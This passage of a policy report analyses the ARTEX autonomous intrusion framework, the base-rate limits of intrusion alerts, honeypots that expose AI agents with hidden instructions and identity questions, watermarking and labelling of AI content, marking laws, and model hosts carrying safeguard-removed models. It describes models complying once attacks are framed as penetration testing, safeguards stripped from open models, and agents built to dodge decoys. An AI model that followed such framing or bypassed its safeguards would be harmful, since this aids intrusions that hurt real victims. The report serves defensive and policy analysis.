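ARTEX is an attack framework, software that lets a language model plan and carry out a network intrusion. The fullest official account is the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a notice dated 13 November. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published the code on GitHub in July 2026, saying it was for authorised penetration testing, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find weak points. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) gives the release date as August. The FBI has evidence of abuse from August onwards, so on either date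 criminals adopted it in less than two months.

An ARTEX user describes a goal in ordinary language, and several AI agents turn it into commands and carry them out with little further help. ARTEX has no model of its own but can connect to closed models such as Claude and GPT, as well as to DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. Investigators mostly found DeepSeek Flash models on the copies that attackers controlled. The FBI says these models are popular because they are fairly capable, they are cheap, and they showed no reluctance when the user presented the job as penetration testing. CAISI had seen the same weakness in GLM-5.2.

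An open model was popular with these attackers, but most of them may not have run private copies. According to Greig, Amazon found groups with links to China using ARTEX to steal credentials for AI services. The groups then used the stolen credentials to access the models they needed for the next round of theft. They depended on hosted services, and the companies running those services could have noticed them.

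Attackers have used the free tool ARTEX against victims in finance, government, defence, energy, healthcare and several other fields. Some who were seeking money used it to break into South Korean financial institutions and take personal information about roughly 67,000 people. Attackers also used it to break into the backup service of the software company ConnectWise, which gave them a way into the accounts of more than 2,250 of its customers. Greig reports that Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to hackers backed by the Chinese state.

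Some intrusions took under three hours from choosing a target to gaining administrator access. The FBI found ARTEX particularly good at exploiting systems that get less attention than an organisation's main applications, such as supplier portals, servers behind mobile apps and old services left running. Staff are probably also less likely to monitor those systems' logs.

The attacks did not always succeed. The FBI records that security software blocked attempts to move from one machine to the most important servers. It also records that agents listed which Windows machines lacked a particular security product. If an organisation protects 95% of its computers, an agent may therefore locate the other 5%.

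### The removal that did not stop ARTEX

Autumn-27 made the code unavailable on 8 October, after reports of abuse, and denied responsibility for crimes others had committed with it. By then, other people had copies. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day, and the FBI notes that altered versions, archived copies and a commercial edition kept the tool in circulation.

The number most often used to show how far ARTEX spread comes from The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). The article reports 8,427 ARTEX consoles visible on the public internet, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. It draws on research by the security company Intezer, which used records that the company Validin collected by scanning the internet from 1 June to 24 November 2026.

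The console is the web page from which a user controls ARTEX. Every version, including the English translation and renamed copies, shows the same small icon in the browser tab, so anyone who scans the internet can find consoles left open to view. Intezer counted the addresses where the icon appeared.

This method counts visible consoles, not criminals or attacks. Many consoles belong to security researchers and red teams, which are groups that attack an organisation with its permission. The method counts a console twice if it moves to a new address and misses any console behind a firewall. The median console stayed visible for only 8 days, so the total over six months is much larger than the number running at any one time.

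| Count | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Censys, hosts with a visible console | Early November | 1,465 |
| FBI, visible consoles | Early November | Over 1,600 |
| Intezer, consoles online | Week ending 24 November | About 4,200 |
| Intezer, all consoles seen | 1 June to 24 November | 8,427 |

The first figure appears in Lake (2026), *ARTEX*, an article by the internet-scanning company Censys. Greig traces the FBI's figure to Censys as well, so the two don't independently confirm each other. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* gives the only published indication, a rough one, of how many consoles serve criminals. It reports that at least a tenth of more than 1,400 visible copies were in use alongside other malicious tools. The share serving criminals may be higher, since a criminal might keep the other tools elsewhere.

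The removal failed to stop the spread of ARTEX, but it is less certain whether it made the spread worse. Fewer than 10 new consoles appeared each week in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after the removal. The Hacker News presents this as the opposite of what the removal should have achieved. But 831 consoles had already appeared before 8 October, and since so few appeared in August, most of them must have appeared in the five or six weeks before the removal, at an average of well over 100 a week. ARTEX was already growing fast, and press coverage of the attacks was publicizing it. Nobody can know how many consoles would have appeared if the developer had done nothing.

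The English translation may have mattered more than the removal. The original had collected an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, in ten weeks. The translation had nearly 18,500 by 24 November, less than seven weeks after it appeared, and people had copied it more than 6,900 times on GitHub. Even so, only 19% of the consoles with a readable title used English, while 80% used Chinese. The language is evidence of which version people installed, not of where they live.

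ARTEX varies so much that lists of its warning signs also go out of date quickly. Companies often ask for such lists when a new threat appears, so they can block the addresses and file signatures. According to The Hacker News, the security company ReversingLabs examined 184 builds from 11 modified versions and found agents replacing blocked addresses within minutes. The FBI published about 100 addresses in December but advised organisations to check each one before blocking it, because a cloud company may since have given the address to a harmless customer. The lists are still useful for searching old records, but behaviour, such as sign-in attempts exactly one second apart, is a better guide to new attacks.

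### Easy to notice, hard to stop in time

In late September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, without a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC found that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. It named six frameworks: ARTEX, which was the most prominent, Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. It attributed the attacks' low cost largely to the availability of these frameworks alongside cheap open models or illegal resellers of API access.

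The NCSC also reported that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with familiar tools, and that good ordinary security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, since an agent that tries every way in triggers many alerts. In its account of ARTEX, the FBI mentions more than 500 requests in a search for hidden web pages and the listing of over 110,000 entries in an internal directory, which is more than any employee would normally look up.

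The FBI agrees that ARTEX is noisy but warns that attackers may reach their goal before defenders can organise a response. The two agencies are describing different stages of the same attack. An alarm at two in the morning helps a bank with staff on duty, but it does little for a small clinic whose only technician arrives at nine, at least four hours after an intruder could have gained administrator privileges. Prevention helps both, because attackers can't exploit a flaw that has already been fixed, however fast they work. An organisation that can't afford a night shift should therefore spend its money on fixing known flaws, closing unused services and limiting what each account can do.

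Detecting an intrusion late is still useful. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reports that some of the attacks the NCSC described caused downtime, while others gave the attackers a foothold for later activity by agents or people. A defender who finds a foothold the next morning may still prevent the worst of the damage.

The finding that attacks are noisy is also biased, because the NCSC can only describe attacks that somebody noticed, and quiet ones are less likely to be noticed. The agency warns that future frameworks may prioritise stealth. An agent could avoid attention by spacing its requests over weeks, but it would lose the advantage of speed and give defenders more time. A more capable model might avoid this trade-off by making fewer mistakes and so needing fewer requests. UK AISI tests hacking on simulated networks that don't penalise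 models for setting off alarms, so the scores don't show how quiet today's models could be if instructed to avoid detection.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a company's network handles a million sessions a day, 100 of them hostile. Its detector catches 99% of hostile sessions and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of innocent ones. Each day the detector correctly flags 99 hostile sessions, but it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 innocent ones. Only about 9% of the roughly 1,100 alerts are true.

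This is the base-rate problem, which Stefan Axelsson applied to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The general formula is Bayes' rule:

*P(hostile if alert) = P(alert if hostile) × P(hostile) ÷ P(alert)*

In the example, P(hostile) is only 1 in 10,000, so even a small rate of false alarms produces many more false alarms than true ones. In Axelsson's own example, hostile entries were even rarer: he assumed that 20 of a million daily log entries belonged to intrusions. Even if a detector caught all 20 and gave a false alarm on only one innocent entry in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false.

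The next table changes one figure at a time in the first example.

| Change | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Catch every hostile session | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Cut false alarms to 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Ten times as many hostile sessions | 990 | 999 | 50% |

Better detection hardly raises the share of alerts that are true, but reducing false alarms raises it a great deal. The last row implies that as AI makes attacks more common, a larger share of alerts will be true even though the company is worse off.

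Requiring a second sign before raising an alert also cuts false alarms. If the second test had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, 98 true alerts and one false one would remain. Real tests are rarely that independent. A backup program that triggers a test for speed will also trigger one that counts the files it opens. Combining speed with something quite different, such as the use of a key from an unfamiliar address, should work better than combining two measures of speed.

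An attacker's noise similarly helps the defender, who needs to catch only one step of the attack. If an intrusion takes 20 steps and each has an independent 20% chance of raising an alert, the chance of at least one alert is 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99%. But somebody then has to distinguish that alert from the false ones.

Some ARTEX intrusions gained privileged access within three hours. At a steady 1,100 alerts a day, the company would receive about 138 in that time. An analyst who spends ten minutes on each alert can check 18 in three hours, so the company would need eight analysts on duty around the clock to keep up.

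The FBI therefore recommends automating the first steps, such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating affected machines, and having people review the decision afterwards. According to Martin, David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks autonomous defence systems run by AI aren't yet mature enough to rely on. The two positions are compatible, because a simple rule can lock an account without an AI agent deciding anything.

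An automatic rule still makes mistakes. In the example, a rule that acted on every alert would interrupt about 1,000 innocent sessions a day. That may be acceptable if the interruption is a request to sign in again, but it would be dangerous if the rule disconnected a hospital's patient records. A sensible company would let weak evidence trigger only steps that are easy to reverse, and keep drastic steps for evidence that is almost never wrong.

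### Decoys

Decoys come closest to providing such evidence. A honeypot is a fake computer system set up to attract attackers. Employees have no reason to visit it, so nearly everyone who does is attacking or scanning the internet. A false password left in a file works the same way, and should work well against agents that quickly try whatever credentials they find.

A honeypot can also help to tell AI agents from other visitors. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) describe an early public attempt. They set up deliberately vulnerable servers at ten addresses in various countries, gave some of them sensitive-sounding names and listed them in search engines that hackers use. They also hid instructions in the servers' responses, such as a request for any language model reading them to return a meaningless command. Conventional attack programs would ignore the request, and a person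 might comply out of curiosity, but more slowly than an AI agent. In the researchers' own tests, agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds.

In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts, and the researchers identified eight potential AI agents. The true number may be smaller, because one of the eight obeyed the hidden instructions but often paused for more than ten seconds between commands, which is more typical of a person. It could also be larger, because the servers accepted only one common type of remote connection and couldn't detect attackers who used AI only for advice. A test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have produced about 8,000 false alarms, compared with eight potential agents, which is a good reason to combine hidden instructions with timing. The result is a useful baseline from before tools like ARTEX were common, but it doesn't show how many attackers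 use AI today.

Hidden instructions have become less reliable since then, because developers train newer models to resist them. Pasquini and colleagues found that newer models such as Claude Opus 5 often didn't follow them and treated them as a sign that the server was hostile. Their own method requires the agent to give identifying information in order to get something it is trying to obtain. One fake server offers access keys for a set of electrical substations. To get them, the agent has to state which model it runs on, as though the connection required it, and write several short explanations of why it needs the keys.

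When asked to name their model, agents gave a name in 95% of test runs, but gave at least one false name in 32%. One agent running Grok 4.6 identified itself 123 times, using 41 different names, some of which it wrote in several ways. The false names were mostly placeholders or the names of retired models, so the researchers ignored any name on a list of common false ones and took the first plausible name that remained. This rule identified the model correctly in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for accepting the first answer.

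If an agent gave no believable name, the researchers tried to identify the model from its writing style. They broke its explanations into fragments of two to five characters, gave more weight to the distinctive ones and compared the pattern with samples from known models. Using names and writing style together, they picked the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of cases, compared with about 7% for random guessing. When they told six models to give a false name, the names became much less useful, but the writing style still helped.

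A server can identify an agent's harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, by testing how it behaves. Harnesses differ in how long they wait for a slow reply, whether they send several requests at once, and whether they hide parts of a password before the model sees it. The server can test all of these without the agent noticing anything odd. In an experiment with four harnesses, this method identified the correct one 92% of the time.

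These results are impressive but narrow. The researchers knew that every visitor was an AI agent, so the experiments don't show how well the method would separate agents from people. Identifying the model also reveals little about who is responsible. If most ARTEX users run DeepSeek Flash, identifying that model rules out very few of them. The method is more useful for linking attacks when the combination of model and harness is unusual, and for helping defenders choose which systems to test themselves against.

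Attackers can also adapt. Pasquini and colleagues cite an AI tool that recognised widely used honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions explained what to look for, compared with 19% without that help. Another group built agents that skip any computer they suspect of being a decoy. This could also help defenders somewhat, because an agent wary of decoys might leave some real systems alone.

Some researchers design decoys that take over the computer an attack comes from. This can yield much better evidence, but it is a form of hacking back, and the computer may belong to another victim the attacker has hacked.

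### Evidence on the attacker's own server

Much of the best evidence about AI-assisted attacks comes from servers that attackers failed to protect, such as the one where the hacker in Addis Ababa left his résumé. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes another open server, which someone had used to scan millions of targets for one known flaw and exploit it more than 900 times. The operator used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, and a harness called OpenClaw to support the work. The server's records also showed that the operator sorted the victims, checked the data stolen from them and spent more effort on the promising ones.

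Each of the 900 victims could have seen only its own small part of this, and might have taken the intrusion for an isolated event, if it noticed at all. Pasquini and colleagues mention a similar case in which the security company Palo Alto Networks learned that an attacker was using DeepSeek with a harness called Hermes Agent, because the attacker had left the session logs exposed. Such finds are valuable but depend on luck, and careful attackers are less likely to make these mistakes. Such cases may therefore make AI-assisted attackers seem easier to catch than they are.

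### What breach reports add

A duty to report breaches lets a government combine what individual victims know. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, generally requires an organisation to tell the regulator within 72 hours of discovering a breach of personal data. Japan has required companies to report serious breaches since 2022.

Breach reports to Japan's privacy regulator were one of the clearest signals of the autumn's attacks, showing an increase that no single company could have seen in its own logs. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reported that the regulator had received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than 7 a day.

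Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total number reported isn't proof of that. Victims have to report a breach even if they don't know what software the intruder used. One attack on a supplier, like the intrusion at ConnectWise, could also produce dozens of reports if each customer files one. News coverage may have prompted companies to check their systems and find older breaches. An eightfold rise is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but it doesn't measure AI misuse.

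Reports would be more informative if regulators also asked when the intruder first got in, when and how the victim noticed, and whether the records contain signs of an agent, such as rapid corrections to failed requests. Regulators could then compare the time attackers needed with the time defenders took. They could also see whether attackers were switching from ARTEX to quieter tools, because victims would start to learn of intrusions from outsiders more often than from their own alarms.

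A report that arrives three days after a three-hour intrusion can't stop it, but it can help the next target if the regulator passes the warning on quickly and leaves out the victim's name. A privacy law also covers only part of the problem, since an attacker who shuts down a factory or steals a weapon design may never touch personal data. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, according to the NCSC's *Cyber chief*, and the FBI has already seen AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide. A government that relies only on privacy reports could miss attacks like these, which it most needs to know about.

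## Marking and recognising AI-generated content

Someone who receives a suspicious photograph, video or letter usually has only the file to examine. The file may carry a provenance mark, which shows where the content came from. The mark can be signed metadata stored with the content or a watermark hidden in the content itself. If there is no mark, a classifier, a program trained to recognise AI-made content, can estimate whether AI made it. Marking depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the model, which a developer can't count on after publishing the weights.

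### Signed metadata

Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, such as the date and camera model in a photograph's file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft, publishes an open specification that makes such edits detectable. It works in four steps:

1. A camera, editing program or AI service records facts about the file, such as which tool made it and whether AI was involved.
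2. It calculates a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered the content.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret digital key, and adds a certificate showing who owns the key. The resulting package is a manifest.
4. The viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and decides whether to trust the issuer of the certificate.

A missing manifest is weak evidence about a file's history. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, adding one is optional, and most platforms strip it out when somebody uploads the file. The first consumer camera to support the system, Leica's M11-P, went on sale only in October 2023. A valid manifest also doesn't prove that a picture is truthful. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes a file's history from the truth of what it shows, and a camera can correctly sign a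 photograph of a staged scene.

People who run an open model themselves can save its output without a manifest. If they were given software that signs everything automatically, the secret key would have to be on their own computers, and a user who extracted it could sign false records. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to the EU's marking rules, makes an exception to its key-protection requirements for this situation.

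### Watermarks added during generation

A watermark is part of the content, so it can remain after the metadata is removed. Google's SynthID marks images using one neural network to make invisible changes to the pixels and another to recognise the pattern. A text watermark slightly influences the choice of words.

The simplest method to follow comes from Kirchenbauer and colleagues' *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability before the software picks one. To add the watermark, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. It draws up new lists for each token. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. The test for a watermark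 is:

*z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))*

*T* is the number of tokens in the text, *G* is the number of green ones, and *γ* is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the bottom is the usual random variation in the green-token count. A high *z* is therefore evidence of a watermark.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a text of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones. Chance would give about 100, with a typical variation of 7, so *z* is about 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high. A text of 40 tokens with the same proportion of green ones (26) has a *z* of only 1.9, and about one unmarked text in 25 would score that high. This is why the EU code exempts very short text and requires a watermark only above 200 tokens, or about 150 words. A watermark is also weaker where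 the model has little choice of words, such as when it quotes a law.

SynthID's version for text replaces the two lists with a tournament, which Dathathri and colleagues describe in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). The software draws several candidates for the next token from the model's probabilities, pairs them off, and uses a secret key to pick the winner of each match. The final winner goes into the text. Winning tokens tend to score higher under the key than other tokens, so a detector can check for the watermark by averaging the scores across the whole text.

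*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic will watermark text generated by future Claude models. Some critics objected that influencing word choice must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who helped lead the drafting of the EU code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. The watermark can help readers recognise Claude's writing, but it contains nothing that identifies the user, so police can't use it to find whoever requested the text.

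Some watermarking methods rely on software that runs alongside the model. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Gloaguen and colleagues point out that users of an open model control how it picks its tokens, so they can turn the watermark off. A company that runs the same model for customers could still leave it on.

### Watermarks in the weights

Some researchers have tried to train the watermark into the model, so that it appears in the output without extra software. Stable Signature, published by Fernandez and colleagues in 2023, was an early success. They retrained the part of an image generator that produces the final picture, so that every picture contained a fixed hidden signature. Even after cropping a picture to a tenth of its area, they could identify its origin more than 90% of the time, with a false alarm rate below one in a million.

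Text has proved harder. In *Can you Finetune your Binoculars?*, Elhassan, Orvieto and colleagues (2025) trained two small additions to a language model together, one to write marked text and the other to detect it. They had to trade off the strength of the mark against how natural the text was and how well the model did its job. *MarkTune* (2025) tries to reduce this trade-off by rewarding the model during training for text that is both good and easy to detect.

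A watermark in a model's weights also has to survive changes to the model. Gloaguen and colleagues argue that a watermark fails in most realistic situations if it disappears when users compress the model, combine it with another or train it further, because people routinely do these things to open models for legitimate reasons. The best results available are modest. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports that its method still detected 70% of marked texts after 300 steps of further training and 37% after 1,500 steps, compared with 48% and 23% for the best earlier method. In each case, the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of unmarked texts.

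A false-alarm rate of 5% is too high for most uses. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 essays, 100 of which come from a marked model that somebody has trained for a further 1,500 steps. The detector would catch 37 of the 100 and wrongly accuse 45 of the 900 honest students, which is the same base-rate problem that affects intrusion alerts. *OpenStamp* (2026), which builds the mark into the last layer of the model, detects marked text better than the earlier methods it was compared with, but leaves statistical guarantees to future work. Without a reliable limit on false alarms, a school or court shouldn't punish anyone on the basis of such a test.

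Watermarks generally survive ordinary handling much better than deliberate tampering. In guidelines that Z.ai helped to write, Tse and colleagues list the lack of enforceable labels among the risks of releasing model weights, and warn that disinformation and phishing are harder to recognise without them.

A model trained on watermarked text can pick up traces of the watermark. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports a test that found such traces when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. A result that strong would occur by chance less than one time in a million. Although watermarks weren't planned for this use, a company could use such a test to show that an open model had learned from its closed one.

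### Classifiers for unmarked content

A classifier needs no cooperation from the person who made the content, so it is the only one of these methods that could catch a careful user of an open model. Its developer trains a program on genuine and AI-made examples to give each item a score, then chooses a threshold above which the program flags an item. Lowering the threshold catches more AI-made content but also wrongly flags more people's genuine work.

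Classifiers are weak against new generators because they learn from those that existed when their developers trained them. Anyone can alter an open model, so there may be thousands of versions whose output is missing from the training data. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra and colleagues tested free detectors on fakes that had circulated on social media in 2024. Scores on a standard measure of telling fakes from genuine files were 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older tests. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic experts.

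Text classifiers have a poor record too. The one OpenAI released in January 2023 recognised only 26% of AI-written text in the company's own evaluation, and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it within six months. Detectors have improved since, but so have the models whose text they have to recognise. The experts who wrote the EU code concluded in June 2026 that detectors for unmarked content weren't mature enough to satisfy the law, so the code leaves them optional and allows companies to let only verified experts see the results.

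The table compares the methods.

| Method | Who has to cooperate | When the user controls the model | Main risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | The maker, and every platform that handles the file | The user can leave it out | Treating a missing manifest as proof of a fake |
| Watermark added during generation | Whoever runs the model | The user can turn it off | False alarms on short text |
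| Watermark in the weights | The developer | It is there by default but may not last | Misses after further training |
| Classifier | Nobody | It still works, if the output resembles its training examples | Accusing innocent people, missing new generators |

### What platforms do with the marks

Most people will never inspect a file's metadata, so they rely on platforms to read the marks and display a label. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested whether platforms do this. On 21 September 2026 they used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable marks. The researchers uploaded them to four platforms, which accepted 59 uploads. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of these uploads (61%).

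| Platform | Uploads labelled | AI labels visible without opening the description |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 60% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 100% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 100% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 82% |

The last column comes from a separate collection of 10,722 public posts. Instagram labelled the most uploads, but viewers would miss many of its labels unless they opened the description.

TikTok checks for C2PA metadata, according to its own policy, yet it missed an image and a video from OpenAI that carried it. When the researchers downloaded their posts again, most of the original marks were gone, though Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still recognise their own marks. This supports the EU code's general requirement for two layers of marking, because a watermark can survive when a platform discards the metadata.

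The platforms may be improving. Rijsbosch and colleagues mention an earlier test in 2026 by the publication Indicator, in which YouTube labelled about half the uploads, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%. But that test used only Meta's, Google's and OpenAI's models, so the results aren't directly comparable.

Posts by ordinary users are a harder test, because some will have lost their marks and others never had any. The researchers examined 400 posts found with search words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and judged 43 of them to be deepfakes, or fakes that could pass as genuine. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a platform's label. With so few cases, the true rate for such posts could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The deepfakes in the study had a median of 160,000 views where view counts were available.

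Even these results may be too favourable, because the researchers counted a post as AI-made only if they could see clear signs of it. Five posts they had judged genuine or uncertain turned out to have an AI label. Both the researchers and the platforms may have missed the most convincing fakes. The study also can't show how many of the unlabelled deepfakes came from open models, since a missing mark looks the same whatever the cause.

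Professional campaigns often don't disclose their use of AI either. By 11 October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos for the US midterm elections that were at least partly AI-made. More than 70% did not disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (2026). Some used AI only in place of stock footage, which deceives voters much less than a fabricated speech by a candidate, so the finding measures poor disclosure rather than deception. The law can do something about poor disclosure without watermarks, because a campaign that pays for advertisements is much easier to identify than an anonymous account.

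### What the law requires

The EU, California and China have all made some marking compulsory. The table shows the main duties and when they begin.

| Law | Who has to act | Main duty | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of AI systems that generate content | Mark the output so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
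| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Organisations and professionals who use AI | Disclose deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 942 | Makers of publicly available AI systems | Mark images, video and audio | 2 August 2026, postponed from 1 January |
| California, AB 853 | Large platforms, and sites that offer weights for download | Platforms look for provenance data; download sites don't knowingly offer systems that fail to mark their output | 1 January 2027 |
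| China's labelling measures | Online AI services and platforms | Add visible labels and metadata, and check uploads | 1 September 2025 |

The EU's grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. A company has to mark its content and provide a way to detect the marks. At present, each watermark tends to have its own detector, so someone checking a suspicious picture might have to try several. Companies that sign the code have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together.

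The EU rules cover open-source AI systems but not model weights alone. In its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), the European Commission treats a model published on its own as a component, whose developer has no duty under Article 50. However, a company that builds the model into a chatbot or image generator must mark the output. An early draft of the code would have imposed firm obligations on the model developers that signed it (Slaughter and May, 2026), but the final version only encourages them to build in watermarks. It also lets signatories that use open-source licences ask users in the documentation not to remove marks, while other signatories must prohibit removal.

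The guidelines contain two more gaps. Private individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to disclose their deepfakes, even if they post them on social media. Platforms that only spread other people's content aren't responsible under Article 50. The Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks, and the Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks. Someone could therefore download a bare model, make a deepfake at home and post it, and nobody involved would have broken a marking rule. Other laws, such as those against fraud or defamation, would still apply.

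By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part of the code on marking, according to the European Commission's list. They include Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which have published open models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were not on the list. Signing is voluntary, and the law covers foreign services offered in the EU whether or not their providers sign, but signatories have committed to a specific method that regulators can check.

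California goes further than the EU in one respect. From 2027, AB 853 bars sites that host model weights from knowingly offering a generative system that fails to add the required marks. The word "knowingly" matters because a large site may host thousands of altered copies and can't easily test them all. The National Law Review reported in August that California's disclosure duties applied to images, video and audio but not to text, which leaves out the output of most language models.

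California then changed its law again with SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September 2026. The act removed an exemption for AI systems with a million or fewer monthly users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), and rewrote the duties on detection, provenance data and licensees. Removing the exemption makes it harder for a small service built on an open model to avoid the rules. When AB 853 passed, the penalty was $5,000 per violation, and Mayer Brown (2025) explained that each day counted as a separate violation for AI providers, large platforms and device makers. At that rate, a violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million, which would hurt a start-up far more than a large technology company.

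China's rules are the oldest of the three and put more responsibility on platforms. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's 2025 labelling measures, AI services must add visible labels to content that might confuse the public and record its origin in the metadata. Platforms must check uploads for this metadata and label a post as AI-generated if they find it. If there is none but the user declares that AI was involved, they label the post as possibly AI-generated, and if they detect only traces of AI, they label it as suspected AI-generated. This is a sensible way to use an unreliable classifier, because viewers can see from the label how strong the evidence is. The measures also forbid anyone, including private individuals, to maliciously remove or forge the marks, but enforcing that ban against someone with a private copy of a model still requires finding them.

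### Whether to mark honest content instead

Dishonest users of open models can leave AI-generated content unmarked, so marking genuine content may be more useful. A newspaper wants readers to know which photographs are its own, so it has good reason to sign them and protect its key. A forger can't produce the newspaper's signature without that key, however good the forger's model is, so signatures remain useful even after the weights of a capable model are public.

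The main objection to signatures is that genuine content without one will come under suspicion. A witness may have an old phone that can't sign recordings, or may remove the metadata to avoid being identified. A politician caught on a genuine recording could point to the missing signature and call the recording fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend" in 2019, before convincing fakes were easy to make.

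The objection becomes more serious as more people sign their pictures, because honest people who don't sign come under more suspicion. Suppose 10% of the pictures on some subject are fake and no fake has a valid signature. If only a tenth of genuine pictures are signed, an unsigned picture has an 11% chance of being fake, so a viewer learns almost nothing from the missing signature. If 95% of genuine pictures are signed, the chance rises to 69%. Viewers would then be right to be suspicious, but 31% of unsigned pictures would still be genuine, and these would probably come disproportionately from people with old equipment or a reason to hide.

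Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which labelling AI content made people less willing to believe true claims illustrated with AI, and more willing to believe misleading AI content that had no label. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) points out that labels can show how an image was made but not why, so viewers still can't tell from a label whether the maker meant to deceive them.

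Platforms also mislabel human work as AI-generated. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, offered a way to appeal these labels. YouTube has since begun to let creators remove labels that its own detection system applied, though not those based on more reliable signals. This compromise is reasonable for honest creators, but it also lets dishonest ones remove correct labels.

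Signing is still the better option for content people urgently need to verify, provided platforms keep the signatures and nobody treats a missing one as proof of forgery. Election announcements are a good place to start. If an election authority signs its notices, voters can check a polling date against a signed notice. This works whether a false date came from an open model, a closed model or a person.

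## Acting through model hosts, cloud providers, resellers and payment firms

Once somebody has spotted misuse, an intermediary can often respond fastest. It can close an account in minutes under its own terms of service, without knowing the customer's real name, while a prosecutor needs evidence and a suspect. Most people who misuse an open model still need at least one of the companies in the table.

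| Intermediary | What it can see | What it can refuse | What the law asks of it | Where users go next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model host | Files, descriptions, uploaders' accounts | To host a model, or to offer it without a login | In the EU, to act on reports of illegal content | Another host, or private copies |
| Inference provider | Requests, answers, account details | A request or a customer | Little about misuse; privacy law limits what it can pass on | A laxer provider, a reseller, a private copy |
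| Cloud provider | Who pays, which chips they rent and for how long | A customer | In the US, export licences for some large foreign customers | Smaller clouds, other countries, their own chips |
| API reseller | Requests and payments | A customer | Not to use stolen accounts | Another reseller |
| Payment firm or bank | Payer, payee and amount | A payment or a merchant | Identity and money-laundering checks | Cryptocurrency, free services |

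### Model hosts

Hugging Face is the main site for sharing open models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, reported that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". These tags all mean that someone has removed the model's safeguards. The count includes models of every size and skill level, so it doesn't show how many would be useful to a hacker. But by November the site also had copies of GLM-5.3 with the safeguards removed. In Anthropic's tests, the model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and in a separate test it complied with every harmful request once its restrictions were removed.

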